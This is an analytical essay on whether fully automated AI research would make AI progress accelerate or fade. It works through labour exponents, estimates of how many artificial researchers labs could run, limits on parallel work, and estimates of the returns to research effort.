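With the same compute, a fourfold acceleration gives $4^{0.55} \approx 2.15$. Greenblatt credits algorithms with two-thirds of AI progress and larger training runs with the rest, which AI labour doesn't speed up. Overall progress would therefore be

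$$\tfrac{2}{3} \times 2.15 + \tfrac{1}{3} \approx 1.75$$

times as fast. To reach 2, algorithmic progress has to be 2.5 times as fast, which takes an acceleration of about 5.3.

Nearly everything depends on the exponent 0.55, which is a judgement rather than a measurement. Greenblatt considers anything from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible. Putting other values into his formula gives:

| Exponent on labour | Acceleration needed to double overall progress |
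|---|---|
| 0.7 | 3.7 times |
| 0.55 | 5.3 times |
| 0.3 | 21 times |
| 0.25 | 39 times |

Anthropic's fortyfold figure thus corresponds to an exponent of about 0.25, a little below Greenblatt's range. If that exponent is right, compute matters far more than labour, and even very many artificial researchers would help less than people expect. The two sides may also be measuring different things, since Greenblatt suggests that Anthropic might mean a fortyfold answer on its staff survey, which he thinks mostly captures "vibes".

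Later evidence slightly favours Greenblatt. METR's best guess for October implies that AI alone made Anthropic's progress about 1.8 times as fast, which would require a fourfold acceleration under Greenblatt's formula. By then, staff informally estimated their own gain at about twelvefold. Taken literally, that estimate implies that doubling progress would take an eighteenfold gain, still less than half of Anthropic's figure. But METR would not be surprised by a total speedup of only 1.3 times, in which case Anthropic's caution would look justified.

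### Small improvements or rare ideas

People who disagree about judgement often also disagree about how AI has advanced so far. Anthropic holds that "eureka" moments such as the Transformer come years apart, and that most progress in between is incremental. Researchers make something bigger, see what breaks, fix it and try again. AI is already good at this kind of work, and automating it would automate most of what advances the field.

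In Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert describes research as a messy process in which people explore data, build up intuitions and sometimes commit to a large training run on a hunch. Lambert expects AI to be good at raising a score, but doubts that this produces the sort of idea that led to GPT-3. In his own work on Tülu 3, an open model, a small set of artificial data meant to teach the model to follow instructions also made it better at mathematics. Lambert calls this "a lucky find" because nobody could have reached it by trying to raise a score.

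Lambert wrote this in 2025, and some of it is out of date. He cited the complaint that models had made no discoveries despite having read everything, but models made discoveries in mathematics in autumn 2026. The point about GPT-3 is harder to dismiss. It was not an agreed target, as a famous conjecture is, and its developers had to decide that a much larger language model was worth the money before anyone could show that it was.

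However, lucky finds don't clearly give people an advantage, because an organisation that runs a hundred times as many experiments will come across more surprises, as long as something notices them. Lambert's team noticed theirs because they also tested the model on mathematics, and an agent can run a wide set of tests after every experiment. Recognising that a surprise matters is harder than noticing it, and the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested dropped good ideas after one poor result.

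Both pictures are partly true, so the important question is whether small improvements can continue without the next big idea. Suppose that half of today's progress comes from small improvements, which AI makes ten times faster, and half from rare ideas, which it doesn't speed up at all. If the two simply add together, total progress becomes

$$0.5 \times 10 + 0.5 = 5.5$$

times as fast. If instead the small improvements run out and everybody has to wait for the next idea, Amdahl's law applies:

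$$\frac{1}{0.5 + 0.5/10} \approx 1.8$$

In the second case, AI would quickly work out everything that a new idea makes possible, then stall until someone had another. Progress would come in bursts, so we could infer little about the next year from a fast one.

Even then, the wait might be shorter than it used to be. Cheap experiments make it easier to find out whether a strange idea works, and one person with a good idea no longer has to persuade a team to build it. This helps least with ideas that work only at enormous scale, because a small experiment may make them look useless. A company can afford only a few large experiments, so somebody still has to choose which ideas to test at that scale.

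## How many AI researchers could run, and how well they could share the work

If AI research is fully automated, how much faster AI improves will depend on how many AI researchers a company can run and how much each extra one adds. A company could probably run millions, but the millionth researcher's contribution is much harder to estimate.

### Where "millions of researchers" comes from

Chan and colleagues divide the number of tokens a company's chips can generate in a day by the number that one researcher's daily work would take. (A token averages about three-quarters of an English word.) They put OpenAI's capacity at around 10 trillion tokens a day. For the researcher's day they use METR's RE-Bench tests, where models wrote 500,000 tokens on average in runs of up to eight hours. That gives

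$$\frac{10^{13}}{5 \times 10^{5}} = 2 \times 10^{7}$$

or 20 million researchers. A day's work might take ten times more or fewer tokens than this, so their range runs from 2 million to 200 million. The leading companies employ thousands of human researchers.

The method comes from Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy*, which estimated 7 million workers in October 2025, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. Most of the uncertainty is over how many tokens make up a working day. People think at about 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in eight hours, which would imply 80 million workers. But GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens on a task that takes a person one hour, which implies only 2.4 to 24 million. An older approach, which divides OpenAI's computing power by an estimate of the human brain's, gives about 100,000.

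The RE-Bench figure may be too low for a full day of expert work, because it measures how much models wrote in up to eight hours, and the human experts were still slightly ahead at that point.

A more recent case allows a rough check. In September 2026 OpenAI set about 10,000 agents to work on the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that the agents found the equations can break down. The work took 88 hours and 130 billion output tokens, according to noze's *Navier-Stokes and augmented intellectual work*. That is 13 million tokens per agent, or about 1.2 million for every eight hours. If a researcher's day takes that many, OpenAI's 10 trillion tokens would be enough for 8.5 million researchers, well inside Chan and colleagues' range.

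### Running costs and other uses for the chips

The calculation assumes that expert-level AI will take about as much computing to run as today's systems, but it may take more. The programmer Simon Willison calculated that 300 billion output tokens from GPT-6 Astra would cost $15 million at public prices, or $50 per million tokens. Epoch AI used a price of $10 per million for GPT-5 a year earlier. Prices include profit, so they are an imperfect guide to how much computing a token takes. If expert-level AI needed five times as much computing per token, the estimate would fall from 20 million researchers to 4 million.

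High running costs would probably delay the use of millions of AI researchers rather than prevent it. The cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*. If that trend continued, an AI researcher that was 13 times too expensive would be affordable a year later. Part of the fall, though, comes from better chips rather than better software.

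A bigger problem is that the chips in this calculation are already in use. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used about 44% of its computing power to run models, mostly for customers, and the rest for training and experiments. To get 20 million researchers, OpenAI would have to switch off ChatGPT. If it used a tenth of that capacity for research, it would have 2 million researchers on the central estimate and 200,000 on the low one. It could also take chips from experiments, but then it would run fewer experiments.

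Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's statement from July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. A share can't exceed 100%, so it must have started at 1% or less, and it can grow 100-fold again only if it is still at 1% or less. The total stock of chips is growing too. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the growth in spending on compute at fourfold a year for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI.

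So "millions" is a reasonable estimate, and a few hundred thousand would not be surprising. Either is far more than any company employs now.

### Duplicated work and the cost of coordination

Doing the same research twice doesn't produce twice the progress, as Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. If two teams discover the same algorithm, the second discovery is worth almost nothing. By contrast, a company that doubles its factories and workers can make at least twice as many goods, because it can do everything twice.

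Agents already duplicate each other's work, even when they share notes. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) describes two agents improving the same software. One submitted a change that set a new best score, and two minutes later the other submitted its own version of the same change, with the same score. The slower agent had read the shared log at the start of its session and hadn't looked again. That agent then posted a note to claim its next direction, but the two overlapped again, because a note helps only if the other agent checks the log in time.

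Agents can avoid this by talking to one another more, which also has a cost. The number of pairs in a group of *n* researchers is

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

which is 45 for ten researchers and about 500 billion for a million. Nobody would let a million agents all talk to each other, so a company would need managers, summaries and divisions, and each layer takes time and loses some information. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), named after Fred Brooks's 1975 book on why adding programmers to a late project makes it later, found that efficiency per agent rose at first as teams grew. In larger teams, coordination costs brought diminishing returns.

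The largest controlled test so far is from Microsoft. Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agensh*, gave teams of agents six hours to rebuild large programs from scratch without internet access, and measured the share of tests that the result passed:

| Agents | Average over five programs | Pandoc, a document converter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.3% | 33.9% |
| 8 | 20.7% | |
| 32 | 26.5% | |
| 128 | 28.8% | 50.9% |
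| 1,024 | | 55.1% |

Adding agents kept raising the scores, but on pandoc the last 896 agents added only four percentage points. The scores may understate how much those agents contributed, since the last tests to pass are probably the hardest.

Time is a fairer measure. On pandoc, 128 agents passed 30% of the tests within half an hour, while a single agent took between two and six hours, so using 128 times as many agents made the work roughly four to twelve times faster. Economists often assume much better returns. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), for example, raises the number of researchers to the power of ¾ (the λ of growth models), which would make 128 times as many researchers 38 times as productive. But work on one program over six hours is harder to share than work across a whole field, which has many projects for researchers to spread out over.

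Results on research tasks are mixed. In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026), running four agents in parallel helped on three of four tasks, and raised the average best score by 21% on one of them. The fourth task, improving the training of a small language model, is the closest to AI research, and the extra agents brought no gain there. The agents' progress still levelled off when they could communicate.

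### Shared blind spots

Some duplication is worthwhile because nobody knows at the start which approach will work. Nelson (1959) concluded in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, a study for the US Air Force, that running several competing projects is often most efficient in the early, cheap stages of development, especially when the advance sought is large.

This helps only if the attempts differ. Suppose each researcher has a 5% chance of noticing a good idea. If a hundred researchers think independently, the chance that at least one of them notices it is

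$$1 - 0.95^{100} \approx 99.4\%$$

If they are perfect copies who all notice the same things, the chance is still 5%. Real copies fall somewhere in between, because they start from different instructions and their output is somewhat random. Trammell considers the lack of diversity a severe limitation today, even if every copy were as clever as Einstein. In his example, a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

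A company could train its copies to differ from one another, and Trammell expects AI teams to eventually be more varied than human ones. The company could also mix in models from other developers, but models from different developers sometimes make the same mistakes about which research directions are promising.

### Work that has to happen in order

Some work can't be shared out however well the researchers coordinate. Take a project that would keep one researcher busy for 100 days. Half of it consists of steps that each depend on the result of the one before, and the other half is independent tasks that any number of people can divide between them. With *n* researchers it takes

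$$50 + \frac{50}{n} \text{ days}$$

Two researchers finish in 75 days, ten in 55 and a thousand in just over 50. A million would finish about an hour sooner than a thousand. Amdahl's law applies again, but here the part that doesn't speed up is the work that has to happen in order.

With more chips, researchers can sometimes run experiments at the same time that they would otherwise run in sequence. Suppose a training method involves ten choices with ten options each, and the best option at each step depends on the earlier choices. A researcher who settles them one at a time needs 100 experiments in ten rounds. Trying every combination at once takes a single round but 10 billion experiments. Trammell gives the extreme case of testing every possible model. Even if each number in a 10-trillion-number model could only be 0 or 1, nobody could store all the possible models, let alone test them.

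The example is too pessimistic in one respect, because a company wouldn't put a million researchers on one project. It could run a thousand projects at once and finish a thousand times as many in the same 50 days. But many of the best projects in AI research build on the results of earlier ones, so they can't all start together. How much this matters depends on how much of the field's work has to be done in sequence, which nobody has measured well.

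### Trammell's ceiling

Standard growth models allow for duplicated work, but they assume that each doubling of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many there already are. Trammell argues that this can't be right, because it implies that enough researchers could achieve any amount of progress in any amount of time. Even if a robot factory hired all of today's engineers, with today's tools, its productivity wouldn't double within ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably over several rounds.

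Trammell therefore adds a ceiling, the amount of research effort that a field can use productively at one time. In the simplest form,

$$\text{useful research effort} = \min(R, P)$$

where *R* is the effort available and *P* is the most that current methods can divide up, coordinate and put back together. The ceiling can rise. Trammell calls whatever raises it "parallelization technology", which includes accurate simulators, faster chips and better software for managing teams of agents. What happens after full automation depends on how fast *P* grows:

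- If *P* grows at least as fast as the supply of artificial researchers, the ceiling makes no difference, and the standard models are right.
- If *P* grows faster than the technology itself but more slowly than the supply of researchers, progress still explodes, but more slowly.
- If *P* grows only fast enough to support steady exponential growth, automation may raise the pace of progress without making it accelerate indefinitely.

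We can't learn from the history of research which of these will happen, because fields have usually had fewer researchers than they could use. Suppose a field grew from 100 researchers to 5,000. Its records would look the same whether its methods could have accommodated 10,000 researchers or 10 million. Past data can show how progress responded to more researchers below that limit, but a company with 20 million artificial researchers might be far above it.

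The benefit of adding more AI researchers probably declines gradually rather than hitting a hard ceiling. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that a growing AI workforce first takes on the research that is easiest to divide, so each further increase helps less. The pandoc results seem to fit this pattern better, since the gains shrank steadily but hadn't stopped at 1,024 agents. Even a gradual decline would make the standard models too optimistic about very large workforces.

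Some evidence suggests that companies can train models to share work better. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a mid-sized model to work as an organisation of up to nine agents, one of them the chief executive, and based the reward on the whole group's performance. During training, the agents began to appoint more team leaders and review each other's work more often. The trained organisations scored about the same as a single agent given the same number of tokens, in roughly a third of the time, but brought no benefit on coding tests. Two other models without this training mostly did worse in the same set-up than on their own, so putting agents in a group with a message board isn't enough.

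Giving agents specialised roles helps too. *AReaL-RSI* (2026) compared three ways of organising agents that were trying to speed up small programs for AI chips. In all seven comparisons, agents that shared their experience and had specialised roles produced faster programs than either agents that only shared their experience or agents that worked independently. The advantage over sharing alone ranged from 1.3% to 33.9%.

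All of these teams are far smaller than a workforce of millions. OpenAI's 10,000 agents show that a very large group can do something remarkable, but nobody has reported how far 1,000 would have got. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same research problem, such as the nanoGPT speedrun, for a fixed time. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) comes close to this. Its agents made about 10,000 runs in two weeks and cut the number of training steps from the human baseline of 2,990 to 2,930, a 2% reduction. But the company didn't vary the number of agents, so we learn little about when adding more stops helping.

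Trammell doesn't think the ceiling will necessarily prevent an intelligence explosion, or even delay one. He expects automation to produce a large one-time jump in how many researchers can work together, since new copies start with the same knowledge as the old ones and don't need years of training. They can also exchange code and experiment logs directly. After that jump, raising the ceiling further is a research problem that the artificial researchers would also be working on.

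### More, faster and smarter researchers

All these limits apply to adding more researchers. Automation could also produce faster researchers and smarter ones, which would help with work that a larger team can't speed up. In the 100-day project:

| Team | Days for steps in order | Days for shared work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 researcher | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| 1,000 researchers | 50 | 0.05 | 50.05 |
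| 1 researcher who is 10 times as fast | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| 1,000 researchers who are 10 times as fast | 5 | 0.005 | 5.005 |
| 1,000 researchers clever enough to skip half the ordered steps | 25 | 0.05 | 25.05 |

Chan and colleagues' calculation gives 20 million researcher-days of work per day, which the company could get from 20 million copies working at human speed or from fewer, faster copies. If each copy did seven researcher-days of work a day, the rate of the Navier–Stokes agents, which could work through the night, about 2.8 million copies would be enough. Speed matters because a single researcher working ten times as fast finishes long before a thousand ordinary ones, and because fewer copies would need less coordination.

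It is hard to say how much faster AI thinks than a person. Epoch AI estimates that the Navier–Stokes agents wrote about five times as many tokens in eight hours as a person thinks in the same time. But GPT-5 needed at least three times as many tokens as a person for a typical software task, and sometimes more than thirty times as many. On tasks like that, an agent writing at this speed might be no faster than a person, though it can also work overnight. Faster thinking also doesn't shorten steps that consist of waiting, such as a long training run.

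Epoch AI notes that millions of AI workers could build up knowledge much faster than people by pooling what they learn on the job. When one human researcher finds out why a method fails, colleagues have to read about it or repeat the mistake. Today's agents pool what they learn mostly through shared notes, which have the problems described above. A company could also train the next model on what all the copies learned, so that every new copy would start with that knowledge.

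The effect of smarter researchers is the hardest to include in the calculation. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes efficiency, which gets more work out of the same chips, from capability, which lets AI do new tasks. Greater efficiency allows more copies to run, but they face all the limits on large teams. Greater capability might produce a researcher who can tell which of a thousand projects is worth doing, so that one team is needed instead of a thousand.

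Chan and colleagues' model of the feedback loop treats a gain in researchers' ability as equivalent to a proportional gain in their number. They call this assumption potentially questionable, because even an extremely large number of mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one genius. A sceptic could argue that 20 million copies of an average researcher might therefore be much less useful than they sound. But full automation requires AI to match people at every research task, including those only the best people do well, and later systems could be better than any human researcher. If one genius can contribute more than any number of mediocre researchers, an AI system that thinks better than the best human could matter more than the number of copies.

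## Whether AI progress would speed up or fade

Once AI does all of the research, each improvement in AI software gives a company more or better artificial researchers, but it also uses up an idea, and the next one is usually harder to find. Progress speeds up if the workforce grows faster than this difficulty, and slows down if the difficulty grows faster, even with millions of artificial researchers.

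The best-known evidence that research gets harder as a field advances comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. As Chan and colleagues summarise it, fields such as computer hardware, agriculture and drug development have needed much more research labour to keep improving at the same rate. AI research probably has the same problem. But better AI, unlike better wheat, provides more researchers for its own field, so we can't assume that AI progress would slow down as progress in those fields would without extra people.

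### The growth equation

Chan and colleagues describe the contest with an equation that economists often use for innovation:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = A^{1-\beta} E^{\lambda}$$

Here *A* is the quality of AI software, *E* is research effort, and *dA/dt* is how fast the software improves. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate, which is the improvement as a proportion of what the company already has:

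$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = \frac{E^{\lambda}}{A^{\beta}}$$

The top of the fraction is the contribution of research effort, and λ (lambda) sets how much extra effort helps. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the growth rate. If λ is 0.5, doubling the effort raises the growth rate by only 41%, because the added researchers partly duplicate one another's work or get in one another's way.

The bottom of the fraction, β (beta), measures how quickly software gets harder to improve as it gets better. If β is 1, each doubling of software quality halves the growth rate that the same effort can produce, so a team of fixed size would take twice as long for each doubling as for the one before.

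With a fixed team of people, progress could accelerate only if β were negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find. Cunningham and colleagues report evidence that ideas get harder to find in industries from agriculture to semiconductors. They add that Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson concluded the same about AI software in a 2025 report for Forethought. An explosion therefore needs the extra feedback loop in which AI does the research.

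Full automation adds that loop by tying *E* to *A*. If new software needs half as much computing to run an artificial researcher, the same chips can run twice as many. If the new software produces cleverer researchers instead, Chan and colleagues assume that this is worth a proportional increase in their number. In both cases, effort is a constant multiple of software quality, or *E* = *kA*. Substituting this into the growth rate gives

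$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = \frac{(kA)^{\lambda}}{A^{\beta}} = k^{\lambda} A^{\lambda-\beta}$$

If λ is larger than β, the exponent is positive and the growth rate rises as the software improves. If the two are equal, the growth rate stays constant, which is ordinary exponential growth. If λ is smaller, the growth rate falls as the software improves.

Economists usually express this as a ratio, r = λ/β, called the returns to research effort. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and fades if it is below 1. The ratio is also easier to measure than λ or β separately. When people did all the research and software improved at a steady rate, the top and bottom of the fraction must have grown at the same pace. It follows that

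$$r = \frac{\lambda}{\beta} = \frac{\text{growth rate of software quality}}{\text{growth rate of research effort}}$$

So if software quality doubled three times while research effort doubled twice, r would be 1.5.

### Estimates of r

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated r in 2025 for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Chan and colleagues report central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9, all above 1 and so implying acceleration. But the 90% intervals are 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2, and only the last, for language models, lies entirely above 1.

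These intervals include values of r for which progress would speed up and values for which it would fade. Suppose software quality now doubles in 4.5 months and λ is 1. Progress would be ten times faster in about a year if r is 2.7, but if r is 0.4, the second doubling would take more than a year and the third more than three years.

Cunningham and colleagues use a cruder method for language models. They estimate that algorithms become about three times as efficient each year, and that staff and chips also roughly triple. This gives

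$$r = \frac{\ln 3}{\ln 3} = 1$$

where the natural logarithm, ln, turns a yearly multiple into a growth rate. Their version of r counts chips as part of research effort, so it isn't quite the same quantity as Ho and Whitfill's. It also depends a lot on which estimate of efficiency goes on top. They list several others, and if effort triples every year, these give:

| What the estimate covers | Yearly gain in efficiency | Implied r |
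|---|---|---|
| Pre-training, small models | 1.5 times | 0.37 |
| Pre-training, largest models | 2.5 times | 0.83 |
| Pre-training, the figure they use | 3 times | 1.00 |
| All stages of training, 2025 estimate | 3.5 times | 1.14 |
| All stages of training, 2026 estimate | 10 times | 2.10 |

The last row seems to favor an explosion most, but research effort has probably grown faster than threefold lately because companies now run so many coding agents. If effort also grew tenfold, r would be back at 1.

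The value of r is probably near 1, with the central estimates leaning towards acceleration. This close to 1, a small error in the estimate can change the forecast from an explosion to a slowdown, or the reverse.

### How quickly progress would accelerate

Chan and colleagues work out what the central estimates would mean. Averaged over the three subfields, Ho and Whitfill's figures are λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.39. The calculation goes as follows:

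1. The exponent λ − β is 0.39, so each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by $2^{0.39} \approx 1.31$.
2. Each doubling therefore takes about 76% as long as the one before.
3. The growth rate rises tenfold after $\log_2(10)/0.39 \approx 8.5$ doublings, which they round up to nine.
4. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, as recent estimates of software progress suggest, nine doublings take

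$$4.5 \times \frac{1-0.76^9}{1-0.76} \approx 17 \text{ months}$$

By then, a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

The tenfold figure is the speed at the end, so it exaggerates how fast progress is over the whole period. In the example, the company gets nine doublings in 17 months, which would take 40 months at today's pace. The most extreme speedup would come just afterwards. If the doublings kept getting shorter by the same proportion, infinitely many of them would fit into 19 months. That can't happen, and Chan and colleagues accept that r must eventually fall below 1 as software approaches physical and computational limits, though nobody knows how far away those limits are.

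A λ of 1.40 is odd because it means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, as if each new researcher made all the others more productive. Normally researchers get in each other's way, and in the trials with teams of agents, adding more agents brought shrinking gains. Economists usually assume that λ is at most 1.

The high value may simply reflect how little the data can tell us. During steady growth, only the ratio of λ to β affects the result. A λ of 1.40 with a β of 1.01 fits such a history exactly as well as a λ of 0.50 with a β of 0.36. After automation the two pairs lead to the same destination, but not at the same speed. Keeping r at 1.39 and redoing the sum gives:

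| λ | β | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Doublings until progress is ten times faster | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 76% | 9 | 17 months |
| 1.00 | 0.72 | 82% | 12 | 23 months |
| 0.75 | 0.54 | 87% | 16 | 30 months |
| 0.50 | 0.36 | 91% | 24 | 44 months |

More ordinary values of λ thus turn a year and a half into two to four years. That is still very fast by the standards of any other technology, but it would give governments and companies much more time to react. (The slower cases also include more doublings, so the software would be far better by the time progress was ten times faster, if the limits allowed it.)

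### What fading would look like

If r is 0.7, just below the bottom of Ho and Whitfill's narrowest interval, and λ is 1, then β is 1.43 and each doubling takes 35% longer than the last. The first takes 4.5 months, the fifth 15 months and the tenth more than five years. After 23 months, software would be about 11 times better than at the start, compared with about 4,000 times better if r were 1.39 and λ were still 1.

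However, this example and Chan and colleagues' own both start from today's pace. A company that went from thousands of human researchers to millions of artificial ones would probably jump to a faster pace at once. In the equation, this jump is part of the constant *k*, which affects the starting pace but not whether progress later speeds up or slows down.

If full automation immediately made software progress ten times faster, with r at 0.7 and λ at 1 as before, the first doubling would take two weeks instead of 4.5 months. Each later doubling would take 35% longer than the one before, until the pace fell back to today's after almost a year. By then the company would have completed nearly eight doublings, or about 35 months of progress at the old rate.

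Sceptics who rely on r being below 1 can rule out endless acceleration, but not three years of progress in one. The size of the initial jump would depend on how well millions of researchers can work in parallel and whether they have enough chips for their experiments. If the jump were only twofold, the pace would return to today's after about 2.3 doublings, or six and a half months, and few people outside the company would notice much.

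### Why the estimates of r could be wrong

The most serious objection is that software and hardware have improved together throughout the available data. If better chips caused some of the gains that researchers credit to better algorithms, the estimate of r is too high, and software alone would improve more slowly than it seems to have.

Hans Gundlach and colleagues gave this objection a solid basis in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They found that many of the gains from better algorithms depend on scale. The Transformer, for example, greatly outperforms older network designs in large training runs but only slightly in small ones, so someone who invented it in a world with few chips would have gained little from it.

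Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with two formulas for AI capability *C*, where *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is the compute for training. The usual assumption is that the two multiply:

$$C = A \times T$$

An extreme version of Gundlach and colleagues' finding would be

$$C = \min(A, T) \times T$$

in which better algorithms help only as long as the company has enough compute to use them. Suppose *A* and *T* are both 10. Both formulas give a capability of 100, and if *A* and *T* always grow together, nobody can tell the formulas apart. Now freeze the compute and let an army of artificial researchers raise *A* to 1,000. The usual formula gives 10,000. The extreme one still gives 100.

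Reality is somewhere between the two. Cunningham and colleagues also point out that researchers may have found algorithms suited to large scale because companies kept buying chips. People had little reason to look for methods that work best with a fixed amount of compute, though academic groups, which have fewer chips, do look for them to some extent. Artificial researchers with a fixed stock of chips would have every reason to look for them too. This is a good reply, but it doesn't show how many such methods exist. For now, we should lower our estimate of r by an unknown amount in response to the objection.

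Another problem is that Ho and Whitfill measure labour by counting the different people who published papers in a subfield. This leaves out engineers who train models but never publish, and researchers in other fields whose ideas turn out to be useful. The Transformer, for instance, relies on a kind of shortcut between layers that came from work on computer vision, so the researchers who did that work contributed to language models without being counted.

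Counting only authors could make the estimate of r too high or too low. Suppose software quality triples each year while the number of authors doubles, which gives an r of 1.6. If the total number of contributors tripled each year, the true r would be 1, and if it grew by only half, the true r would be 2.7. Leaving people out doesn't bias the estimate if their numbers grow at the same rate as the number of authors, but nobody knows whether they do.

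Chan and colleagues also mention reasons why r might be higher than estimated. Most estimates cover only pre-training, so they miss improvements in later training and in the tools that models use. They also measure how efficiently companies *train* models, whereas the size of an AI workforce depends on how cheaply companies can *run* them. The price of running a model of a given ability has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the ability. Better chips account for part of that, but even the low end is faster than the usual estimates of how quickly training efficiency improves. Whether r is also higher for running costs is unknown, since it depends on how much research effort went into lowering them.

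Economists tested these equations on industries that grew by a few percent a year. An AI industry in which software quality doubles every few weeks would be far outside that range. The equations also treat progress as continuous, but a company has to wait for training runs to finish.

These problems don't justify ignoring the estimates, since both sides need some view of r and confident sceptics have no better data than confident believers. But the estimates are too imprecise for the second decimal place in "1.01" to mean anything.

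### Whether the loop is strong enough already

The condition r > 1 applies after full automation. Cunningham and colleagues ask a similar question about the present, when AI does only part of the research. They call an acceleration "self-sustaining" if AI can keep speeding up its own progress without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training compute. A company that doubles its pace partly by buying more chips doesn't meet this standard.

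They measure AI's abilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and multiply three quantities:

- **The return to research.** This is their version of r, which they take to be 1.
- **How much research effort rises with each ECI point.** This is the unknown, *x*.
- **How many ECI points a company gains from better algorithms.** From past models, they estimate 6.5 points each time efficiency rises by a factor of about 2.7.

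The acceleration sustains itself if the product is above 1:

$$1 \times x \times 6.5 > 1, \quad \text{so} \quad x > 0.15$$

Gaining one point takes software that is about 15% more efficient, so if r is 1, a model that scores one point higher must make research about 15% more productive for the next point to come as quickly.

To see whether AI does this, they compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet from February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points more. If researchers became four times as productive over those 16 points, as Anthropic's staff reported, the gain per point is

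$$\frac{\ln 4}{16} \approx 0.09$$

or about 9%. Multiplied by 6.5, this makes the loop a little over half as strong as it needs to be. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so the true strength is probably lower.

More recent evidence doesn't change this much. Claude Fable 5.2 is roughly 28 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic's staff now claim a twelvefold gain, which over that range also comes to about 9% per point. METR's assessment of Anthropic implies a gain of only about 4% per point, if AI sped up progress by a factor of 1.8 in a year when the best models gained about 14 points, and if progress is proportional to research effort.

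The threshold is as uncertain as the measurements, though, because it assumes that r is 1. If r were 1.9, the highest of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates, the threshold would fall to 8%, and a 9% gain would exceed it. If r were 0.7, the threshold would be 22%. In a note by two of the paper's authors, METR calls the calibration "very loose" and doesn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

An average over nearly two years can also hide a recent change. Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to keep rising, since going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2. This makes sense, because a model that can do only 5% of the work barely helps researchers, even if it gets much better at that 5%. Chan and colleagues think the newest systems are probably nearing the threshold.

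One experiment suggests that more AI effort currently runs into diminishing returns very quickly. In July 2026 Cunningham and others at METR compared how much people and AI agents could speed up the training of a small language model for the same money. Human work cost roughly $2,500 for each 1% of speed-up. Agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their performance levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. If that were true of research in general, a company couldn't get much more progress by running its agents for longer and would have to wait for better ones. However, the experiment covered only one problem, where people had already found most of the easy gains.

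Even a loop that passes the threshold might not stay above it. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", because AI will be better at improving some parts of training than others. Suppose a training run has two parts that cost the same, and AI can improve only one of them. By Amdahl's law, even making that part free would only halve the total cost, so the spurt ends unless AI learns to improve the other part. Some parts also have a limit on how much they can improve. Code that already uses half of a chip's theoretical speed can at most become twice as fast.

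Investment could keep AI progress accelerating even if software improvements alone can't. More capable AI earns more revenue and attracts more investment, which pays for more chips and data, which make AI more capable still. Cunningham and colleagues add this loop to the software loop, so two loops that are each too weak to sustain acceleration might sustain it together. The investment loop would be slower, since new data centres take time to build. Acceleration that depended on it also wouldn't be a *software* intelligence explosion, but that difference may not matter to someone asking whether AI will become superintelligent.

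### Whether progress has sped up so far

If AI were already greatly speeding up its own development, we might expect to see it in how quickly models improve. The ECI is useful for checking this because it rises by about the same number of points each time the compute behind a model is multiplied by a given amount. Steady exponential progress therefore appears as a straight line, and acceleration as an upward bend.

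Using data up to December 2025, Epoch AI found that progress sped up around April 2024, with the best score rising by about 8 points a year before then and 15 points a year afterwards. The 90% interval for the speed-up is wide, from 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold, and the change could have come at any time from March 2023 to August 2024.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether progress had sped up on four measures. It fitted eight kinds of curve to early data and checked how well each predicted later models' results. Progress had sped up on three of the measures: the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests. The best description was one straight line for older models and a steeper one for "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Some steadily accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the data aren't enough to tell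 whether the change was sudden or gradual.

The fourth measure showed no acceleration. It uses machine-learning tasks that give a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Companies have focused on training models for mathematics and programming, not for these conditions. The speed-up may therefore be much smaller in areas where a computer can't easily check the answers.

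This acceleration is poor evidence for a feedback loop, because it came with a new training method that people invented when AI did very little AI research. It shows that one good idea can double the pace, which matters if progress depends on rare ideas, but a feedback loop would have to keep increasing the pace.

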